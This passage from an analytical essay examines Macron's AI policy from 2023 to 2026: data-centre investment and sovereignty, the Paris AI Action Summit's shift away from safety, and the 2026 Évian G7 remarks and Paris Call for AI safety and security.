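- **Mistral** chose Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, for its own first data centre, with 18,000 Nvidia systems. Blockchain News described it as the first step towards 200 megawatts across Europe by 2027.

Requests for power followed a similar pattern. Data-centre projects had reserved 5 gigawatts of grid capacity at the end of 2024, 14 gigawatts in November 2025 and nearly 21 gigawatts in October 2026, according to Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026), which relayed the Shift Project's figures. The latest figure is fourteen times the data-centre capacity France had installed. Macron had plainly made France attractive to investors, but reserving capacity costs far less than building a data centre, and some of these projects will never be built.

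### Does a data centre in France make France sovereign?

French companies accounted for only 9% of the reserved capacity. *Data centers en France* (Kloetzli, 2026) cites a European Commission report that expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to run 65% of Europe's data centres by 2028. *Follow the money* (Lahaye, 2026) found that American investment funds were among the main backers of the French boom, while French builders, electrical suppliers and energy companies competed for a small share of the work.

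Critics conclude that Macron presented dependence as independence. In *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), the École de guerre économique, a Paris business school, urged France to build data centres but said that hosting one does not guarantee sovereignty if the operator, the capital and the technology are all foreign. It asked the state to distinguish in law between sovereign sites and those that merely attract investment. A sovereign site would have a French or European operator, a strategic purpose, and data protected by European privacy law and SecNumCloud, the French state's security label for cloud services.

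The objection is strong on law and supply. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored in France. Nearly all the best AI chips come from Nvidia, and the US government decides who may import them, including for data centres in France.

*Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'implantation des centres de données* (2026), a French Senate bill on data centres, argues that computing and storage on French soil reduce dependence and make the country more resilient. It also counts about 50,000 direct and indirect jobs. The bill passed the Senate and went to the Assemblée nationale in March 2026. The senators have a point, because France can tax and inspect a building on its territory, and chips already installed there would keep working if Washington stopped new deliveries. Relying on data centres abroad is also worse for sovereignty, and the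 Shift Project estimated that 60% of the electricity that data centres use to serve France is consumed abroad.

Having data centres on its soil therefore gives France some control in an emergency, but day to day the owner decides who may use the machines and at what price. Access matters more than location for Macron's original aim of a European rival to OpenAI, because Mistral gains little from a nearby data centre that has rented all its capacity to an American competitor.

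Macron seems to have adopted this view. On 15 November 2026 he asked for part of Europe's computing capacity to be reserved for European companies, according to Njeh (2026), in *IA : Macron veut doter l'Europe d'un gigawatt de capacité de calcul*. He set a goal of one gigawatt before the end of 2028, which he said would let Mistral "stay in the competition", and put the cost at about €50 billion over five years. Investors had by then announced roughly ten gigawatts for France alone. He would have had little reason to set a new one-gigawatt goal if he had expected Mistral to get enough of that capacity in time.

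### "Stop being naïve"

His appeals to customers had also changed. In February 2025 he urged European companies to buy European, and praised the owner of Peugeot and Citroën for signing with Mistral that day. He said that Americans, Chinese and Indians prefer a good product made at home and that Europeans should acquire the same reflex, but immediately assured his guests that he had nothing against American or Asian products. In November 2025, the month of a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, he told Europeans to "stop being naïve". By then, France was pressing for rules that would favour European products in public purchasing.

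On 2 December 2026 Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted eight European companies at the presidential palace, including Mistral, Airbus, Siemens and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. The meeting was meant to help European technology scale up, according to the Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026). The next day Macron spoke at Adopt AI, a business conference in the same hall where he had said "plug, baby, plug". He spent part of the speech asking companies not to replace junior staff with AI (Stanciuc, *Macron says refusing to hire young people because of AI is 'stupidity'*, 2026). He also called for more public and private investment, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment to keep up* (2026). He had promised more of both in 2025 too, but his headline figure then counted only private money.

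Macron said that Europeans who did not want to be consumers of American or Chinese products had to decide to be part of this future. Stenlund (2026), in *Macron ryter ifrån mot företagsledare*, paired the remark with a report by the EU's AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, published three days before the speech. Snabe counted 59 advanced AI models from the United States, 35 from China and two from Europe (including Britain), and gave Europe 12 to 18 months to narrow the gap. By that estimate, Europe has until around May 2028 at the latest, and Macron's gigawatt could arrive on schedule seven months after that.

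## How did Macron treat the dangers of AI beside growth and sovereignty?

Macron spoke of AI mainly as something Europe had to build faster, but he also named dangers. In 2024 the main one was dependence on foreign firms, which he called "insane" in a CNBC interview. At the Sorbonne that April, he proposed a European digital age of majority of 15, below which parents would control children's access to online services. That proposal mainly concerned social media, and AI only indirectly.

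Macron named more of these dangers at the AI Action Summit in Paris. On 10 February 2025 he promised investors that France would keep defending copyright and protecting children and teenagers while it accelerated. The next day he told heads of state and government that AI must respect privacy and human creativity and be secure against cyberattacks and false information, according to The Express Tribune's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025). He had advertised the summit with deepfakes (fake videos made with AI) of himself. By December 2025 he was taking such fakes more seriously, and complained in Marseille that Meta had refused to remove an invented report of a coup in France.

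He was more reassuring about jobs. In the February speech, he described AI systems as assistants that would help people go faster. Almost two years later, he pleaded with companies not to replace junior staff with AI.

### Did he address catastrophic risk?

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass harm or escapes human control. Macron came close to raising it in a speech on 11 February, when he asked for a framework to stop AI from being "used for mass control or destruction". That phrase covers mass harm by people who misuse AI, but the speech alone isn't enough to tell whether he thought AI could escape human control.

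On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, France joined 27 other countries and the EU in declaring that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Less than three weeks later, France, Germany and Italy argued in their joint paper on the AI Act that the risks lay in applications and not in the technology. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because the Bletchley signatories had attributed the potential harm to the models' capabilities.

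After the Paris summit, the foreign ministry's France Diplomatie still listed "the most extreme risks" alongside abuses that were already visible, such as a deepfake scam that cost a Hong Kong company $26 million.

### From "Safety" to "Action"

Britain called the Bletchley meeting the AI Safety Summit. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Mistral, promised to publish how they would handle severe risks from their models. Governments and companies expected, according to TVC News, to use the Paris meeting to define red lines, levels of risk that would require an international response, but they did not define any there.

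Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, explained its new agenda to members of parliament on 5 February 2025. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), she said that Macron had decided more than a year earlier, after Bletchley, to hold the summit. The organisers wanted to make the subject more concrete by showing uses in health, industry, climate and education, and they had a "clear" economic objective of putting France and Europe on the world map of AI. Safety remained on the programme as "trustworthy AI", one of five themes alongside the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. A background note from the Élysée (2025) described a coalition of companies that would make Europe a breeding ground for international AI champions.

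Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, presented the change as a natural next step. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she said that past summits had laid the groundwork for safety and that this one was about action. But the groundwork was incomplete because nobody had agreed on the red lines.

The strategy Bouverot described also carries a safety risk. She wanted a "third way", distinct from the American and Chinese approaches, built on smaller open-source models for specific uses. Open models suit a continent worried about dependence, because a foreign supplier can't take back a model that a company has already downloaded. But the developer can't withdraw it either if someone finds a dangerous use. Benoît Tabaka of Google France told the same hearing that Google had kept its most powerful model, Gemini, closed to control how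 people used it. The risk is smaller for the small, specialised models Bouverot had in mind than for a model that could rival OpenAI's, which Macron wanted from Mistral.

### The Paris declaration and the refusals to sign

The Bletchley signatories had named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern and warned of problems in keeping AI under control. The Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains nothing comparable. In the one short paragraph out of six that covers trust and safety, its signatories praised the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on "the risks of AI to information integrity". They gave more room to unequal access to AI, its energy use and its effects on work. The newsletter cafetech,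 in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, had already judged from a leaked draft that the text could mark a big step backwards, or forwards in some people's view.

Fifty-seven countries signed, including China and India, but the United States and Britain did not (the official list has 58 entries because Estonia appears twice). A British spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The United States had given no reason at that point.

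Britain's objection was close to the safety researchers', though Britain was moving away from the word "safety" too. Three days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

### The case for rules, and Vance's case against them

US Vice President JD Vance told the summit on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Shortly afterwards Macron said, "We need these rules for AI to move forward," and insisted on international governance, according to the Oman Observer's *AI development 'needs rules', says Macron* (2025).

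Macron based his argument on trust, warning that if governments and companies broke it, whole sectors would not adopt AI, and within a few years many citizens would say "We do not want this". On this view, rules help growth because people use a technology more when they believe it protects them. Breton had similarly argued in 2023 that the AI Act would help start-ups, but he was thinking of companies' confidence rather than the public's.

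The argument works best for harms that users notice, such as fraud or leaked medical records. A model with a rare but disastrous flaw can be popular and trusted until the flaw appears. The need for trust therefore gives companies little reason to look for dangers that none of their customers can see, which were the dangers that most worried the Bletchley signatories.

The gap between Macron and Vance was also smaller than their speeches suggested. The Oman Observer noted that they agreed 2025 was not the year for new AI regulation. Macron was defending the principle of rules, but the evening before he had told investors "We will simplify". PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Emmanuel Macron at Paris AI summit* lists innovation and rapid acceleration first among his three messages from the summit, followed by trust and international governance.

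### The critics and the organisers

The harshest account, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, came from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. RUSI wrote that the organisers had "excised" risk rather than just given it a lower priority. Other groups hastily arranged talks in hotels around Paris on security threats and company safety frameworks. Discussion of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, took place in a back room. Delegates heard in the opening address that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction, which is evidence of the summit's mood but not of Macron's own view.

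RUSI added that discussion of current harms was also muted. If so, it is harder to argue that the Paris summit simply shifted attention from remote dangers to present ones. A second RUSI article, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, called the summit a setback for global AI risk management.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris AI Action Summit a "missed opportunity". *AI Action Summit in Paris Urges Accelerated Global Cooperation* (Pinkston, 2025) reports that he expected AI systems to be comparable to a new country full of highly intelligent people by 2026 or 2027, and that he asked governments to act with more urgency. Amodei has a commercial interest here, because strict rules on advanced models could favour companies that can already meet them. The British government, which had no such interest, still thought the summit's declaration did too little to address security.

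Before the summit, Bouverot made the organisers' main case, arguing that training and experimentation would demystify AI and reduce fear of it. People who understood the technology, she said, would see that it was "not science fiction" but a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks. This is a reasonable answer to people who fear AI because they have never used it, but it doesn't address the concerns of Amodei and Bengio, who know the technology well.

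On 31 January 2025, France created the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle, or INESIA. It brings together existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, to study risks to national security, test the reliability of models and support the enforcement of AI rules. France also joined the international network of such institutes, so it had not abandoned the technical work begun at Bletchley. But INESIA is not a new legal body, and it came more than a year after its British equivalent.

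The government still talked mostly about France's strength in AI and the technology's uses. On 6 February 2025, just before the summit, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) celebrated France as an AI champion. In it, Prime Minister François Bayrou warned against obedience and irresponsibility towards machines, and proposed a public debate on how people use AI.

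### Three explanations

A wish to protect French industry may explain much of this, but not all of it. It fits Macron's attack on the rules for foundation models in December 2023, the economic aims his envoy gave the summit, and his decision in November 2025 to make simplification one of three European priorities, as Science Business reported. But he also promised in front of investors to defend copyright, which makes it harder for developers such as Mistral to get the large amounts of text they need to train their models. And he defended rules just after Vance had attacked them, when he could have pleased the same investors by keeping quiet.

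He may instead have sincerely believed that nearer harms mattered more. He had been warning about illegal content and undeclared fakes since VivaTech in 2023, and he kept returning to children and disinformation. If he believed this, he should have wanted strict rules on the uses of AI that harm people now. But in November 2025, France asked to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses. That request is the strongest evidence against this explanation, although he could have cared about these harms and still thought companies needed more time to prepare.

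Macron may have chosen mild wording for the declaration to keep the United States, China and India involved, although the United States and China had both signed a much stronger text at Bletchley. He co-chaired the summit with Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, and told investors on 10 February that he wanted to work with all three countries "whatever the geopolitics will be". China and India did sign. But by 2025 the United States had a new president who disliked AI regulation, and the milder text failed to win him over and also lost Britain's support.

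Concern for industry probably best explains Macron's European policy, since he was willing to delay even rules on how AI is used. The Paris declaration owed more to diplomacy, because he needed wording that dozens of governments could sign.

### Évian: advanced AI in the wrong hands

Macron's language about danger became more specific in 2026. On 17 June, at the end of the G7 summit he hosted in Évian, he called for international regulation of advanced AI. He wanted to keep such systems from authoritarian regimes and from individuals who could threaten digital security or society, the Norwegian site Digi.no reported. He added that nobody could ignore AI's effect on democracies any longer. He said several democratic powers, which he did not name, would start building a platform for common standards.

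This was a warning that people could misuse a powerful model, whatever its developer intended. It also made the diplomacy of 2025 harder, because China could hardly join a group of democracies that wanted to keep advanced AI from authoritarian states.

Sovereignty was part of the same appeal. The week before, the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful models, which showed how quickly Europe could lose access to models it did not make. According to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*, Macron asked Washington to share advanced AI and asked democracies to regulate it together. The two requests are compatible if the democracies trust one another's safeguards, so Europe has a practical reason to want common standards.

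France stayed out of the next large initiative. On 21 September, the leaders of more than twenty countries, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, declared that AI must remain under human control. They called for safety tests before release and independent evaluations, and proposed examining an international oversight mechanism. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted France's absence but cautioned that not signing did not necessarily mean opposing. Macron may have preferred to lead his own initiative, as he did seven weeks later.

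### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November Macron convened about fifty people, in Paris and by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei. He wrote that day that AI had already brought "real risks to our collective security". Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists his priorities as independent public assessment of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

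The meeting produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), whose backers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models (the most advanced ones) and managing their risks. Among the efforts they were building on, they mentioned a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", apparently the September declaration that France had not signed.

Six countries signed Macron's Paris Call: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) counted only eight countries at the meeting, so Macron had exchanged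 the broad support of 2025 for a smaller group willing to discuss severe risks.

The Call is a political declaration and is not legally binding. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but did not agree on shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call was too weak. Still, leading American developers made these promises in public, so critics can hold them to what they said.

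The EU's AI Act already requires much of this for the most capable models. Macron attacked those rules in Toulouse in 2023, and three years later he was asking the world to do voluntarily much of what they require.

The Call therefore departs from Macron's 2023 preference for regulating uses. Under it, frontier models are evaluated for what they can do, before anyone knows how customers will use them. Like the two-tier approach that France rejected in 2023, the Call singles out the most powerful models. The method has changed less, since the French, German and Italian governments had also wanted voluntary commitments without immediate sanctions. Macron already wanted common rules for American and European companies in 2023, so an international agreement suits him better than a European law.

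The change also placed little burden on French industry. In 2023, rules on models threatened Mistral, the company he hoped would catch up with OpenAI. By late 2026, nearly all the most advanced models were American or Chinese, so most of the evaluation work would fall on Mistral's competitors. He may have changed his mind because the models had become more dangerous, but the Call alone can't show this, since it required little sacrifice from him.

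Macron still wanted to restrict some uses of AI. The day after the meeting, Euronews' *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children* (2026) reported his demand for a ban as France drew up a charter to protect its citizens from AI. He also continued to pursue growth, and on 2 December he issued a second appeal with a similar name, the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026).

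Britain, which will chair the G20 in 2027, wants the group to take up international AI standards, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). That would bring the United States and China back into the discussion. Macron's term ends in May 2027, so his successor will probably represent France at the summit.
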